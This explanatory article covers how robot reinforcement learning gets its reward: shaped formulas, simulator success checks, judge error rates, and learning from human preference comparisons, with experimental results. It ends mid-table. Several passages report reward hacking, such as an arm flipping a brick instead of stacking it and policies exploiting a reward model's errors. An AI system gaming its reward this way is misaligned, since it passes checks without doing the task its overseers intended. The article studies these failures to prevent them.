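# Learned and human evaluators as sources of reward in robot reinforcement learning

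## Why a robot in training needs an evaluator

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program acts, the result is given a numerical score called the reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the program so that high-reward behaviour becomes more frequent. Researchers use this method to teach robots to grasp, stack, open drawers and walk. They do much of this work in simulation, where a physics program models the robot and its surroundings, so failed attempts don't damage anything.

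The reward sometimes comes from a formula written by an engineer, and sometimes from a person or a model that rates or compares recordings of the robot. An evaluator is a person or model that scores the robot's attempts for training. A judge is an automated evaluator that works from images or video.

### The training loop

In a simple example, a simulated arm stands at a table with a cube and a shallow tray, and the instruction is "put the cube in the tray". The policy is the learned program that chooses the arm's actions. Many times a second, it receives an observation, such as a camera image and the joint angles, and outputs an action, such as a speed for each joint. The simulator computes the action's effect on the arm and the cube, then produces the next observation. One attempt from start to end is a run, which papers also call a rollout, episode or execution. In *Data-efficient Deep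 Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated arm to stack Lego bricks and cut each run off after 150 steps of 50 milliseconds, or 7.5 seconds.

In the usual formulation, each step t also yields a reward r_t, and training aims to maximise the expected value of the discounted sum

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where γ is a number slightly below 1, so that a reward now counts for more than the same reward later. Training then goes round in a cycle. The current policy, with some randomness in its actions, produces a batch of runs. Each run collects its reward. The algorithm changes the policy's parameters so that actions which led to more reward than expected become more probable, and the changed policy produces the next batch.

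At first the arm moves at random. If it happens to push the cube towards the tray in one run and earns a higher reward, pushing becomes more common. The instruction affects this process only through the reward, so if the reward is highest for a cube beside the tray, the arm will learn to put it there.

Popov and colleagues report that learning their full stacking task takes just under 10 million steps, which comes to almost 140 hours of arm time, or some 67,000 full-length runs. No one can watch all of them, so human judgments usually reach the policy through a reward model, which is trained to output a number that reinforcement learning then maximises.

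### Writing the reward by hand

The simplest reward for the cube task is 1 when the cube lies in the tray and 0 otherwise. An untrained arm will almost never reach that state by accident, so nearly every run earns 0 and the algorithm has almost nothing to learn from. Engineers therefore add shaping rewards, which are smaller rewards for partial progress. In the Lego task, Popov and colleagues gave 0.125 for fingers close to the first brick, 0.25 for a brick at least 3 centimetres above the table and 1 for a finished stack. They also tried versions with additional rewards that rose smoothly as the distances shrank.

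A near twin of the cube task shows how much tuning goes into this. ManiSkill is a collection of simulated robot tasks, and one of them asks an arm to place a small sphere in a shallow bin. In ManiSkill's *Source code for mani_skill.envs.tasks.tabletop.place_sphere* the success check takes a few lines: the sphere must sit within 5 millimetres of the right spot, horizontally and vertically, it must be nearly still, and the gripper must have let go. The shaped reward is much longer. Before the grasp it pays

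2 × (1 − tanh(5d))

where d is the distance in metres from gripper to sphere. The tanh function climbs from 0 and levels off at 1, so the payment is about 0.5 at a distance of 20 centimetres and 2 at contact. Once the gripper holds the sphere, the reward is 4 plus up to 1 more as the sphere nears the bin. With the sphere in place it is 6 plus the average of three terms, for an opening gripper, a still sphere and a still robot. Full success pays a flat 13. The gripper term jumps to 16 when the gripper lets go, and a comment in the code gives the reason: releasing the sphere has to outweigh the payment for keeping the robot still.

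The phrase "place the sphere in the bin" doesn't specify these numbers, and a small mistake in them can ruin the training. Popov and colleagues report an arm that kept holding its brick because stacking it would have ended the reward for grasping before the reward for stacking arrived. Another arm flipped the brick over instead of stacking it. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) explains that the reward depended on the height of the brick's bottom face, which turning the brick upside down also raises. A better criterion would also require the top face to be above the bottom face and the bottom face to line up with the top of the other brick, but it is easy to leave out one of these conditions.

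When the score comes from an evaluator, the same behaviour is called reward exploitation, or reward hacking. The policy gains score from the evaluator's errors instead of from doing the task. Krakovna and colleagues still make the basic case for evaluators, which is that it is often easier to tell whether someone has achieved an outcome than to specify it. They add that a policy can game a reward model that has learned the wrong thing.

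### Simulator truth

A simulator can apply a coded success criterion exactly because it already holds the position, speed and contacts of every object. Simulator truth is the outcome computed from that record. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for checking robot behaviour, calls a true-or-false test of this kind on the final state a goal predicate. The test needs the object's exact position and orientation, which a physics engine provides but a camera system can only estimate, so the method is confined to simulation.

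LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated manipulation tasks, builds its tests from a few relations and properties. *Structuring Robotic Harnesses Through Adversarial and Collaborative Play* (2026) follows the same scheme and lists the five its tasks use: On, In, Open, Close and TurnOn. For example, On(bowl, plate) is true when the bowl rests on the plate. A run succeeds if all the conditions of its task hold before a step limit. The cube task would need only In(cube, tray).

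Such a test takes very little computation and can score any number of runs. Wan and colleagues describe several systems that train policies on its pass-or-fail result and use no other reward. More importantly for judging evaluators, a researcher can give an evaluator only the video and then compare its verdict with the test's. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses this method. Its reward models receive camera images, while joint positions and contacts in the simulator determine whether a run was a success, a wrong-object failure or some other failure. In a wrong-object failure, the robot performs the instructed action on an object the instruction did not name, such as putting a blue cube in the tray when the instruction named the red one. In the paper's drawer task, the robot must open the middle drawer by at least 54 millimetres. If the task fails and the robot has pulled the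 upper drawer more than 20 millimetres further out, the run is a wrong-object failure.

The positions are exact, but a person wrote the code that defines success and chose its thresholds. ManiSkill's sphere task has a tolerance of 5 millimetres, while the cube task in *Source code for mani_skill.envs.tasks.tabletop.pick_cube* allows 2.5 centimetres. The sphere task's description requires the robot to be still at the end, but its success check tests for stillness only in the sphere.

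Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Success, Silent Failure*, looked for gaps of this sort in three simulated benchmarks. One check accepted a bottle that the robot had lifted but never shaken, although the instruction asked for shaking. Another ended the run as a success as soon as the gripper was told to open, while the object was still between its fingers and 21 centimetres above its stand. A third rejected a correct pick-up of two bottles because they were not at the centre of the table, which the instruction did not require. When a judge disagrees with the simulator's check, it is reasonable to suspect the judge first, but someone should still look at the recording because the check may be wrong.

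### Why simulation still needs evaluators

A policy trained in simulation needs an evaluator only when there is no sound criterion for success, which is often the case. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) addresses goals that people can recognise but cannot specify, such as a backflip by a simulated robot. The simulator has every joint angle of the flip, but nobody has a formula for what makes a flip look good. Tasks with many stages are also hard to score, because the final state may not show whether the robot did things in a sensible order. *Toward Visually Realistic Simulation* (2026) describes a benchmark that splits evaluation along these lines, using object positions to score basic tasks and a vision-language model (VLM) to assess video of long ones. A VLM takes images or video together with text and outputs text or scores.

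The number of tasks is another reason to use an evaluator, since language models can now generate simulated scenes and instructions in bulk. In *Genie Sim 3.0*, Yin, Huang and colleagues (2026) describe a platform that turns a typed request into thousands of scene variations within minutes. They argue that hand-written success criteria limit the scale of testing and make each new task expensive, so they have a vision-language model assess the recorded runs instead.

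This argument is weaker now that a language model can also write the criterion. In *SEES* (2026), a language model receives the instruction, the names of the relevant objects and the documentation of the simulator's functions, and writes a success test that supplies the reward. The test still uses the exact simulator state, but no human has to program it. The generated test may not match the instruction, a problem that hand-written tests share.

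Some simulators provide no object positions or other internal state that a success test could check. A learned world model, for example, generates only video of what would follow from the robot's actions. *WorldArena 2.0* (2026) notes that, in its own training set-up, the ordinary success test needs internal spatial states that generated video lacks. A policy trained inside such a model has to get its reward from an evaluator that works on images.

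Physical robots are in the same position, and they account for much of the interest in judges. It makes sense to test a judge where the right answer is known before using it to train a real arm. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) includes simulated recordings in its test of judges because simulation remains a primary setting for training and evaluating failure detectors.

### Three forms of verdict

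Evaluators give three main kinds of judgment. A success label is a yes-or-no judgment of whether a run achieved the task. A progress score rates how far the run got, for instance from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 5. A pairwise preference indicates which of two runs, or parts of runs, is better.

Suppose that in run A the arm picks up the cube, carries it over the tray and lets go, and the cube stays in the tray. In run B the arm picks up the cube and carries it most of the way but lets go too early, and the cube hits the rim and ends up on the table.

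| Form of verdict | Run A (cube in tray) | Run B (cube dropped at the rim) |
|---|---|---|
| Success label | success | failure |
| Progress score, 0 to 1 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Pairwise preference | better | worse |

The success label is the easiest to check against simulator truth, and turning it into a reward takes little work. *π*0.6* (2025), on a policy that learns from its own experience, gives a rule that fits almost any task. Each step earns −1, except the last, which earns 0 if the run succeeds and −C if it fails, where C is a large constant. If runs A and B both last 40 steps, and only A succeeds, A totals −39 and B totals −39 − C. The policy therefore earns more by succeeding, and more still by succeeding quickly. However, the label treats run B the same as a run in which the arm never moved, so early in training, when every run fails, it cannot distinguish better failures from worse ones.

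A progress score can, but somebody has to choose the number. One careful observer may give run B 0.6 and another 0.4, because the cube ended up back on the table. The score also depends on how much of the run the evaluator sees. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a single image may not show how far a task has advanced, because progress depends on what happened earlier. The last frame of run B shows a cube on a table, much as the first frame did, so a judge with only that frame might reasonably answer 0.

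To give a preference, an evaluator compares runs instead of choosing a number, which people often find easier. But knowing that A is better than B is not enough to tell whether either run succeeded, and reinforcement learning needs a number for each run, so the comparisons must be converted into numbers. A single model can also combine different forms of evaluation. *Robometer* (2026) presents a model that outputs progress and success for each frame and learns partly from comparisons between runs.

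*Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) sorts 114 methods into five families by what they estimate: Outcome (whether the task is done or will fail), Absolute Progress (how far along the task is), Relative (which option is better), Temporal Value (which stage the run has reached and how much time or reward is still to come) and Hybrid (a combination of several of these).

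### Counting an evaluator's errors

An evaluator produces a false positive when it scores a failed run as a success, and a false negative when it scores a successful run as a failure. The table compares an invented judge's labels with the simulator's true outcomes on 100 invented runs of the cube task, from a policy that still fails nine times in ten.

| | Judge: success | Judge: failure | Total |
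|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator truth: success | 8 | 2 (false negatives) | 10 |
| Simulator truth: failure | 27 (false positives) | 63 | 90 |

The judge is right on 71 runs out of 100, which is its plain accuracy. That figure is a poor guide, because a useless judge that answers "failure" every time would be right on 90. Balanced accuracy removes the advantage. It is the average of the share of successes and the share of failures that the judge gets right, here

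½ × (8/10 + 63/90) = ½ × (0.8 + 0.7) = 0.75

A judge that always answers "failure" gets every failure right and every success wrong, so it scores 0.5, the same as guessing. Navasardyan and colleagues use this measure because their sets of recordings contain different mixes of success and failure, and plain accuracy would favour a judge that defaults to the more common answer.

Of the 35 runs that the judge passed, 27 are failures, so in training more than three quarters of the rewards from this batch would go to runs that did not do the task. If the same judge scored 100 runs from a better policy, one that succeeds half the time, it would pass 40 successes and 15 failures, and only 27 per cent of the rewards would be misplaced, although its balanced accuracy is 0.75 in both cases.

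## Turning human comparisons into a reward

Later robot work builds on Christiano and colleagues' method for turning human comparisons into rewards. Other researchers had already trained programs from such comparisons, but on smaller problems, and some assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of hand-coded features. Christiano and colleagues instead represented the reward with a neural network and applied their method to simulated robots with dozens of degrees of freedom, or independent ways to move.

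### Clips and answers

The method trains two networks, the policy and a reward model that scores each step from the robot's current observation and action. Three processes run side by side:

1. The policy acts in the simulator, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to maximise the sum of the reward model's outputs.
2. The program cuts pairs of short clips from these runs and sends them to a person, who compares them.
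3. Supervised learning fits the reward model to all the answers collected so far, and the updated model supplies the rewards for the first process.

None of the processes waits for the others, so the person keeps judging the policy's current behavior.

The clips last 1 to 2 seconds. Those in the robot tasks last 1.5 seconds, or 15 to 60 simulator steps depending on the task. The two clips usually begin in different situations, so a rater may have to compare an arm reaching for a cube with an arm already carrying one. Raters are told to pick the clip in which better things happen and to consider only what they can see in the clips.

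Raters can answer left, right, tie or "can't tell". Choosing left or right puts all the weight on that clip, and a tie gives each clip half. The program discards the pair if the rater can't tell.

In the robot tasks, a quarter of the comparisons are collected at the start, using behavior from the untrained policy. The rate of comparisons then declines, falling to half its initial value by two million steps. This gives the reward model a reasonable start and leaves some labels for situations that only a more skilled policy reaches.

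### The Bradley-Terry model

Fitting the reward model requires a rule that links rewards to answers. Christiano and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952 that estimates the strengths of competitors from the results of paired contests. Chess ratings work in much the same way, since the gap between two players' ratings gives the probability that one beats the other. Here the competitors are clips, and a clip's strength is the sum of the predicted rewards over its steps. If the two sums are R₁ and R₂, then

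P(first clip preferred) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

The predicted probability that a person prefers the first clip depends only on the difference between the two clips' summed rewards. Suppose the arm lifts the cube in the first clip and only nudges it in the second, and the reward model's outputs add up to 2.0 and 1.0. The difference is 1, so the predicted probability is 1 / (1 + e⁻¹) = 0.731.

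People sometimes press the wrong button even when one clip is plainly better, and the formula makes too little allowance for this. At a difference of 10, it puts the chance of the unexpected answer at about 1 in 22,000. Christiano and colleagues therefore assume that 10 per cent of answers are random, which changes the prediction to

0.9 × 0.731 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.708

The cross-entropy loss measures how badly the model's prediction fits the rater's answer. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to that answer. If the rater chose the first clip, the loss is −ln 0.708, or about 0.345. If the rater chose the second, it is −ln 0.292, or about 1.231. For a tie, the loss is the average of the two, about 0.788.

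Training changes the reward model's parameters to reduce the total loss over all stored answers. In this example, a vote for the first clip would widen the gap between the sums slightly, while a vote for the second would narrow it by more, because the model had given that vote a lower probability. The assumption about random answers also limits the harm from a mistaken vote, since the loss from one answer can't exceed −ln 0.05, or about 3, however large the gap.

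A single comparison isn't enough to identify which of the 15 to 60 steps made a clip better. The reward model can only learn this from many comparisons, by finding what the preferred clips have in common. The comparisons also don't determine the zero point of the reward. Adding 1 to the model's output at every step would raise the totals of two equally long clips by the same amount, leaving every predicted probability unchanged. Christiano and colleagues therefore rescale the rewards to an average of zero and a fixed spread before using them to train the policy.

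### Choosing which clips to compare

The reward model would learn little from most pairs of clips because it already predicts the answer. To find better pairs, Christiano and colleagues train an ensemble of several reward models, usually three. Each model learns from its own random sample of the stored answers. The policy's reward is the average of their rescaled outputs.

The program draws ten times as many pairs as it needs, has each model predict the rater's choice, and keeps the pairs on which the predictions vary most. If the three models predict that the rater will prefer the first clip with probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, the rater's answer will show that at least one of them is wrong. If all three predict 0.7, the answer will probably change the models less. Christiano and colleagues would ideally choose pairs by how much the answers would improve the reward model. They call their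 method a crude approximation to this, and they found that it made results worse on some tasks.

A second safeguard limits overfitting to the stored answers. The program holds out a fraction 1/e of the data, about 37 per cent, from each model's training, and adjusts a penalty on large parameters to keep the loss on these held-out answers between 1.1 and 1.5 times the loss on the training answers.

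### Results on simulated robots

Christiano and colleagues tested the method on eight tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. In some, a simple robot such as a one-legged hopper or a four-legged "ant" has to move to the right. In others, an arm has to reach a point or a cart has to balance a pole. They kept each task's reward formula out of training and used it only to measure the outcome. They removed the formulas' penalty on large torques because raters can't see torques. They also removed the rule that ends a run when the robot falls, because an early ending would have given the policy information about the goal.

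The raters were mostly contractors who did not know the tasks or the algorithm. Each answer took them 3 to 5 seconds, so the 700 answers for one task took 35 minutes to an hour. For comparison, the researchers also trained with synthetic labels from a program that always picks the clip with the higher true reward.

With 700 labels, the method nearly matched reinforcement learning on the true reward in all eight tasks, although training was less stable. With 1,400 synthetic labels, it did slightly better than training on the true reward. The researchers suggest that the learned reward was easier to learn from because it gives credit to behaviour that usually comes just before high reward.

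Human labels ranged from half as efficient as synthetic ones to equally efficient, depending on the task. This range is approximate because the human results come from a single training run per task, while the other results are averages of five runs, and because one of the researchers did the rating for two of the tasks.

On the Ant task, the human labels did clearly better than the synthetic ones. Raters had instructions to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright, which turned out to be a good intermediate goal. The true reward also included a bonus for staying upright, but it was less useful. Part of the improvement therefore came from the instructions, which acted as a form of reward shaping.

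The method is most useful where no reward formula exists. Christiano and colleagues trained the hopper to do repeated backflips, landing upright each time, using 900 comparisons and less than an hour of a person's time. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that the policy trained for about 70 hours of simulated time during that hour. At 1.5 seconds a clip, the person saw about 45 minutes of the training, or about 1 per cent. The researchers also spent two hours writing a backflip reward by hand, which multiplies the speed of backward rotation by a factor that grows with height. This reward also produced a backflip, but they found it much less elegant than the one trained from comparisons. They used another 800 comparisons to train a two-legged "cheetah" to move forward on one leg.

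### What happened without each component

Christiano and colleagues tested which parts of the method mattered by removing them one at a time and retraining on the robot tasks with 700 synthetic labels. They did the same for a set of Atari video games.

The most important result is that when all the labels came from the start of training, the reward model captured only part of the true reward, and a policy that maximised this part could behave bizarrely. The clearest case was Pong, where the policy learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and sometimes repeated the same rally endlessly.

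*Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017) explains how reward exploitation happens. The policy keeps exploring after the feedback stops and reaches situations that no person has judged. The reward model has to extrapolate there, and if it predicts too high a reward for some situation, the policy will learn to reach that situation. This can happen even if every label is correct. Regular new comparisons counter it because a person keeps seeing the policy's latest behaviour and can mark it down.

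Another test trained the reward model on scores instead of comparisons. A program supplied the true total reward of each clip, and the model learned to predict it. On the robot tasks, this worked much worse than learning from comparisons, probably because the rewards varied widely in size. That variation makes exact numbers hard to predict, whereas a comparison only requires the right order. In the Atari games, neither method was consistently better.

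Because the scores in this test were perfectly accurate, the test can't show whether people give better comparisons than scores. On that question, the researchers report only that, in their experience, people found it much easier to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores.

Clips also worked much better than single frames. The reward model learned more from a longer clip than from a short one, though less per frame. With very short clips, raters spent most of their time working out what they were looking at. The researchers chose the shortest clip length at which rating time began to increase in proportion to length.

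### Reducing the number of labels

*PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) reduced the number of comparisons with two changes. The first was to keep every step in memory and recalculate all the stored rewards whenever the reward model changes, so the policy can learn from the same experience many times. Christiano and colleagues had used a type of reinforcement learning that learns from each batch of runs and then discards it, partly because the reward model keeps changing and old rewards go out of date.

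The second change addresses the start of training, when the policy moves at random and a rater sees two clips of meaningless twitching. PEBBLE first lets the robot explore without any human input. For each state it reaches, it earns

log(distance to the k-th nearest state in memory)

so it gains most by going where it has rarely been. When the questions begin, the clips show a variety of movements that a person can tell apart.

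On three walking and running tasks, PEBBLE matched training on the true reward with 1,400 comparisons. The older method, which Lee and colleagues rebuilt with a newer learning algorithm, fell short even with more labels. Each of PEBBLE's two changes helped when tested separately on a four-legged robot. A program supplied the labels in these experiments.

Lee and colleagues also made the comparisons themselves, and taught the hopper a backflip with 50 of them, compared with 900 in 2017. There is no common measure of the two backflips, so the 18-fold reduction is only a rough guide to the improvement. In another test, a two-legged walker trained on a hand-written reward had earned the maximum score while hopping on one leg. With 200 human comparisons, it learned to use both legs.

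Manipulation required far more comparisons. On six tasks from Meta-World, a set of simulated jobs for a robot arm, Lee and colleagues allowed between 2,500 and 50,000 comparisons per task. At 4 seconds each, 50,000 comparisons would take a person about 55 hours. One reason manipulation needs so many is that the tasks have stages. Hejna and Sadigh (2022) point out in *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL* that nobody can give feedback on where the arm should move a block until the arm has learned to grasp it.

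Hejna and Sadigh's remedy is to train the reward model on other tasks first. A model that has learned from window-opening and drawer-opening should need fewer answers about doors. They use a technique called meta-learning, which looks for starting parameters that adapt quickly. If ψ stands for the parameters and Lᵢ for the comparison loss on earlier task i, then one training step on that task gives

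ψᵢ′ = ψ − α∇Lᵢ(ψ)

where α sets the size of the step. Pre-training searches for the ψ that makes the sum of the losses Lᵢ(ψᵢ′) as small as possible. It therefore judges the starting point by how well the model does after the step. When a new task begins, the model adapts to the first few answers, and each time more answers arrive it returns to ψ and adapts again to the whole set.

This method reached nearly 100 per cent success on almost all of six new Meta-World tasks, using a twentieth of the largest number of labels given to PEBBLE for each task. PEBBLE learned nothing useful from so few labels. However, the method reduces only the number of labels needed for the new task. Pre-training used 10 earlier tasks in 25 variations each, with 6,000 comparisons per variation, or 1.5 million in total. A program could produce these comparisons without human labelling because the simulator supplied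 the true reward. A laboratory without such a set of solved tasks could not do the same.

Hejna and Sadigh then replaced the program with people. They found that people often could not see a difference between the clips in the pairs on which an ensemble disagrees most, such as two clips with slightly different joint angles, so they added a skip button and more randomly chosen pairs. Four users each gave 48 answers on a simple reaching task. The method worked well when at least about 75 per cent of a user's answers agreed with the true reward, and results declined below that.

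In a reaching task on a physical arm, the method's policies transferred from simulation ended 6 centimetres from the target on average, compared with 10 to 13 for PEBBLE. That average still missed the study's success criterion of 2.5 centimetres.

### Asking about one quality at a time

In all these methods, raters judge which clip is better overall, which can be hard for a long household task. Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, give the example of a robot that moves toast from a tray to a plate. In one run it picks up the toast with its gripper fingers, which is unhygienic. In another it uses the spatula, as it should, but drops the toast. Raters will disagree about which run is better, and the same rater may decide differently on different days.

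The method lets raters name the qualities that matter, such as speed, hygiene or neat placement, and compare two full runs on each quality separately. For the toast task, raters compared 295 pairs and gave 1,477 answers, using 41 names for qualities. The reward model takes each quality's name as text, so "fast" and "speed" can lead to similar scores. It applies the same Bradley-Terry formula as before to each quality. Raters can mark two runs as equal on a quality, but the program drops that answer instead of counting it as half a vote for each run.

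Unlike in the 2017 method, the reward model scores every stored run on every quality, and the policy learns to imitate all the runs, good and bad, with their scores written into its instruction. After training, the user writes high scores into the instruction, and the policy produces the kind of behaviour that received high scores. The user can also change the request without retraining, for example by asking for a different bowl.

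Torne and colleagues compared this with simpler approaches on four tasks using a physical arm, running each method 20 times. The table gives the success rates.

| Training method | Set table | Plate toast | Fold shorts | Cube in chosen bowl | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating demonstrations | 0.68 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Imitating demonstrations and successful runs | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.37 |
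| One overall preference, same number of pairs | 0.64 | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.33 |
| One overall preference, about as many answers | 0.77 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Separate preferences for each quality | 0.94 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.81 | 0.75 |

The bowl task favours the new method because the other policies cannot be told which of the three bowls to use. Without that task, separate preferences still average 0.73, compared with 0.39 for overall preferences with a similar number of answers. Overall preferences did no better on average than imitation of the successful runs, which needs only a success label.

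Results were more mixed in two simulated tasks. When the robot had to put two objects into the right containers in the right order, separate preferences led to 84 per cent success and overall preferences to 79 per cent, a gap smaller than the margin of error. In the other task, the robot had to place a nut on a peg quickly. Both kinds of preference led to success in at least 95 per cent of runs, but the policy took about 250 steps with separate preferences and about 390 with overall preferences.

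Success also depended heavily on how the policy used the reward. When Torne and colleagues averaged the separate scores into one number and used it to weight better runs more heavily in training, success on the two-object task fell to 18 per cent, even though the reward model had learned from the same kind of answers.

Each answer took a little over half as long as an overall preference, because raters watched a pair once and then answered several questions about it. With five answers per pair, each pair still took nearly three times as long. The raters' criteria also changed as the robot improved. In early rounds of folding shorts, raters mostly judged whether each fold happened, and later they paid more attention to wrinkles and alignment.

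### Success labels as the reward

Much recent work with physical robots uses a simpler human judgment, a label for whether the run succeeded. *Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL* (2026) describes training on a real arm in which a person enters this label on a keyboard and it serves as the reward. Because there is no learned reward model, the policy has no model errors to exploit. But someone has to watch every run, and the paper aims to give that job to a vision-language model.

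The most prominent example is RECAP, the method the company Physical Intelligence used to train the π*0.6 policy for folding laundry, making espresso and assembling boxes. A person labels each run a success or a failure, and the rule described earlier, which gives −1 per step, turns the label into rewards. The arms receive commands 50 times a second, so a 200-second run contains 10,000 actions, but it gets only one label. RECAP therefore needs a way to tell which actions helped.

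For this it trains a value function, a model that looks at the camera images and predicts the total reward still to come. In a run that will succeed, this is roughly minus the number of steps left. The advantage of a stretch of actions is then

reward during the stretch + value at its end − value at its start

Suppose the value function predicts −30 now and −15 ten steps later. The advantage is −10 − 15 + 30 = 5, because the robot has made 15 steps' worth of progress in 10 steps. If it had dropped the shirt and the later value were −40, the advantage would be −20. RECAP marks an action as positive if its advantage exceeds a threshold for the task and negative otherwise, then adds the mark to the policy's input as text. The policy learns from all the data, good and bad, but always receives the positive mark when deployed.

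The amount of human labelling is modest. For folding T-shirts and shorts, *π*0.6* reports two rounds of 300 runs each, with no human corrections. The starting policy already succeeded most of the time, so the main gain was speed, and the robot folded 50 per cent more items per hour. In a stricter test, a shirt counted as folded only if the collar was centred and faced up, which the starting policy often got wrong. After two rounds of 600 runs, with the success criterion as its only information about the collar, the policy succeeded 97 per cent of the time.

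These figures depend on a good starting policy, which had already trained on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations and succeeded often enough for the labels to separate good runs from bad. Torne and colleagues tried a version of the same method on their simulated two-object task, where few of the stored runs were complete successes. It reached 17 per cent, against 79 per cent for overall preferences, which can still identify the better of two failed runs.

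RECAP also uses a second kind of human judgment. During some runs, an expert watches and takes over the controls when the robot makes a mistake. Each round of box assembly used 360 such runs and 600 that the robot did alone. The method marks every corrective action as positive, whatever the value function predicts. That is reasonable if experts always correct well, but *π*0.6* acknowledges that even experts can't guarantee consistent quality. *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026) adopts the same rule for humanoid robots in shops. *PreferenceFlow* (2026) instead turns interventions into comparisons between short sequences of actions. A model trained on these comparisons then steers the robot's existing policy without changing it.

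Labels for a physical robot can't be checked against a simulator's ground truth. The success rates in *π*0.6* also come from people, who rate each run on several aspects of quality that the researchers combine into one verdict. If raters tend to overlook one kind of failure, they will reward it in training and count it as a success in the final test.

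## How human raters misjudge robot runs

Suppose a person compares two clips from the cube task, one that ends with the cube in the tray and one that ends with it on the table just behind the tray. If the person knows the right answer but presses the wrong key, the error is random, because another person, or the same person a minute later, would probably answer correctly. But if the camera is low and in front of the tray, a cube behind the tray may seem to be inside it, and most people will make the same mistake every time, which is a systematic error.

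More labels reduce random error because wrong key presses are scattered, while correct answers agree. If each rater independently errs on 10 per cent of pairs, a majority vote of three is wrong on only 2.8 per cent. The number of votes needed rises steeply with the error rate. At 40 per cent, it takes about 65 votes on a pair for the majority to be right 95 per cent of the time. A reward model seldom gets several votes on the same pair, but it pools answers about similar clips, with much the same effect. Pooling doesn't correct errors that raters share because of the camera angle. If the angle makes 90 per cent of raters wrongly think the cube is in the tray, a majority of three will be wrong 97 per cent of the time, and a larger vote will be wrong even more often.

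### Simulated raters with known faults

To measure what errors cost, researchers need to know which answers are wrong. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, therefore replaced the person with a program, which they call a teacher, that has access to the true reward and makes errors of a chosen type. Its answers follow a version of the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(first clip preferred) = exp(βS₁) / (exp(βS₁) + exp(βS₂)), with S = Σ γ^(H−t) r_t

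Here r_t is the true reward at step t of a clip with H steps. The teacher picks a clip at random when β = 0 and almost always picks the one with the higher S when β is large. If γ is below 1, early steps count for less than late ones. The teacher can also reverse its answer with probability ε, decline to answer, or declare a tie. The benchmark changes one setting at a time.

| Teacher | Setting | Behaviour |
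|---|---|---|
| Oracle | β → ∞, γ = 1, ε = 0 | Always picks the clip with more reward |
| Noisy | β = 1 | Errs more often when the totals are close |
| Short-sighted | γ = 0.9 | Judges mostly by the end of the clip |
| Mistaken | ε = 0.1 | Gives the wrong answer 10 per cent of the time |
| Skipping | threshold δ | Declines if both totals are below δ |
| Tying | threshold δ | Declares a tie if the totals differ by less than δ |

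The threshold δ is a tenth of the current policy's average total reward per clip, so it rises as the policy improves. The short-sighted teacher puts about two thirds of its weight on the last ten steps of a 50-step clip. The noisy teacher is wrong 47.5 per cent of the time when two clips' total rewards differ by 0.1, and 4.7 per cent of the time when they differ by 3. The mistaken teacher, which resembles a person whose finger sometimes slips, is wrong 10 per cent of the time in both cases.

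Lee and colleagues found that PEBBLE and an updated version of the 2017 method did fairly well with ties and skipped questions but often did badly with the noisy and mistaken teachers. *RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) reports PEBBLE's scores, averaged over five training runs. The walker and quadruped scores are true total reward, and the other two are percentage success rates.

| Task | Oracle | Tying | Skipping | Short-sighted | 10% wrong |
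|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 877 | 931 | 904 | 763 | 749 |
| Quadruped | 620 | 743 | 776 | 623 | 292 |
| Press button | 100 | 100 | 100 | 99.8 | 93.1 |
| Hammer | 37.5 | 53.2 | 55.4 | 48.4 | 36.6 |

The quadruped's score fell by more than half when one answer in ten was wrong. Short-sighted rating lowered the walker's score by 13 per cent and did no clear harm elsewhere. The hammer results vary so much between training runs that the differences among them mean little.

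Allowing ties and skipped questions led to higher average scores than an oracle's perfect answers on three of the four tasks. This is probably because the oracle must choose even between two nearly identical clips, and the reward model then gives a trivial difference as much weight as a large one. A rater who can't see a difference should therefore say so instead of guessing.

Lee and colleagues also tried allowing for rater error, much as the 10 per cent term in the 2017 method does. They trained the reward model on labels of 0.95 and 0.05 instead of 1 and 0, which softens right and wrong answers equally, and this helped very little.

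### Filtering out wrong answers

RIME adds a filter to PEBBLE that tries to pick out the wrong answers. It relies on the tendency of neural networks to learn general patterns before they memorise exceptions, so that an answer which contradicts the pattern has a high loss at first. Suppose the loss on correct answers never exceeds ρ. The reward model then gives every correct answer a probability of at least e^(−ρ), which leaves at most 1 − e^(−ρ) for the wrong one. The loss on a wrong answer is therefore at least

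−ln(1 − e^(−ρ)) ≈ −ln ρ + ρ/2

If ρ is 0.3, wrong answers have a loss of at least 1.35. RIME sets its cut-off near this bound and adds a margin that shrinks during training, because a correct answer about unfamiliar behaviour can also have a high loss. It leaves answers above the cut-off out of the next update of the reward model. But if the loss exceeds 3 ln 10 (about 6.9), which means the model gave the answer a probability of less than 1 in 1,000, RIME reverses the answer and trains on the reversed version.

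The filter needs a partly trained reward model from the start. So before any questions begin, RIME trains the model to predict the exploration reward that PEBBLE uses.

Cheng and colleagues compared the two methods with the same number of answers, from 500 for the walker to 20,000 for the hammer.

| Task | PEBBLE, 10% wrong | RIME, 10% | PEBBLE, 20% | RIME, 20% | PEBBLE, 30% | RIME, 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
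| Walker | 749 | 909 | 490 | 806 | 230 | 493 |
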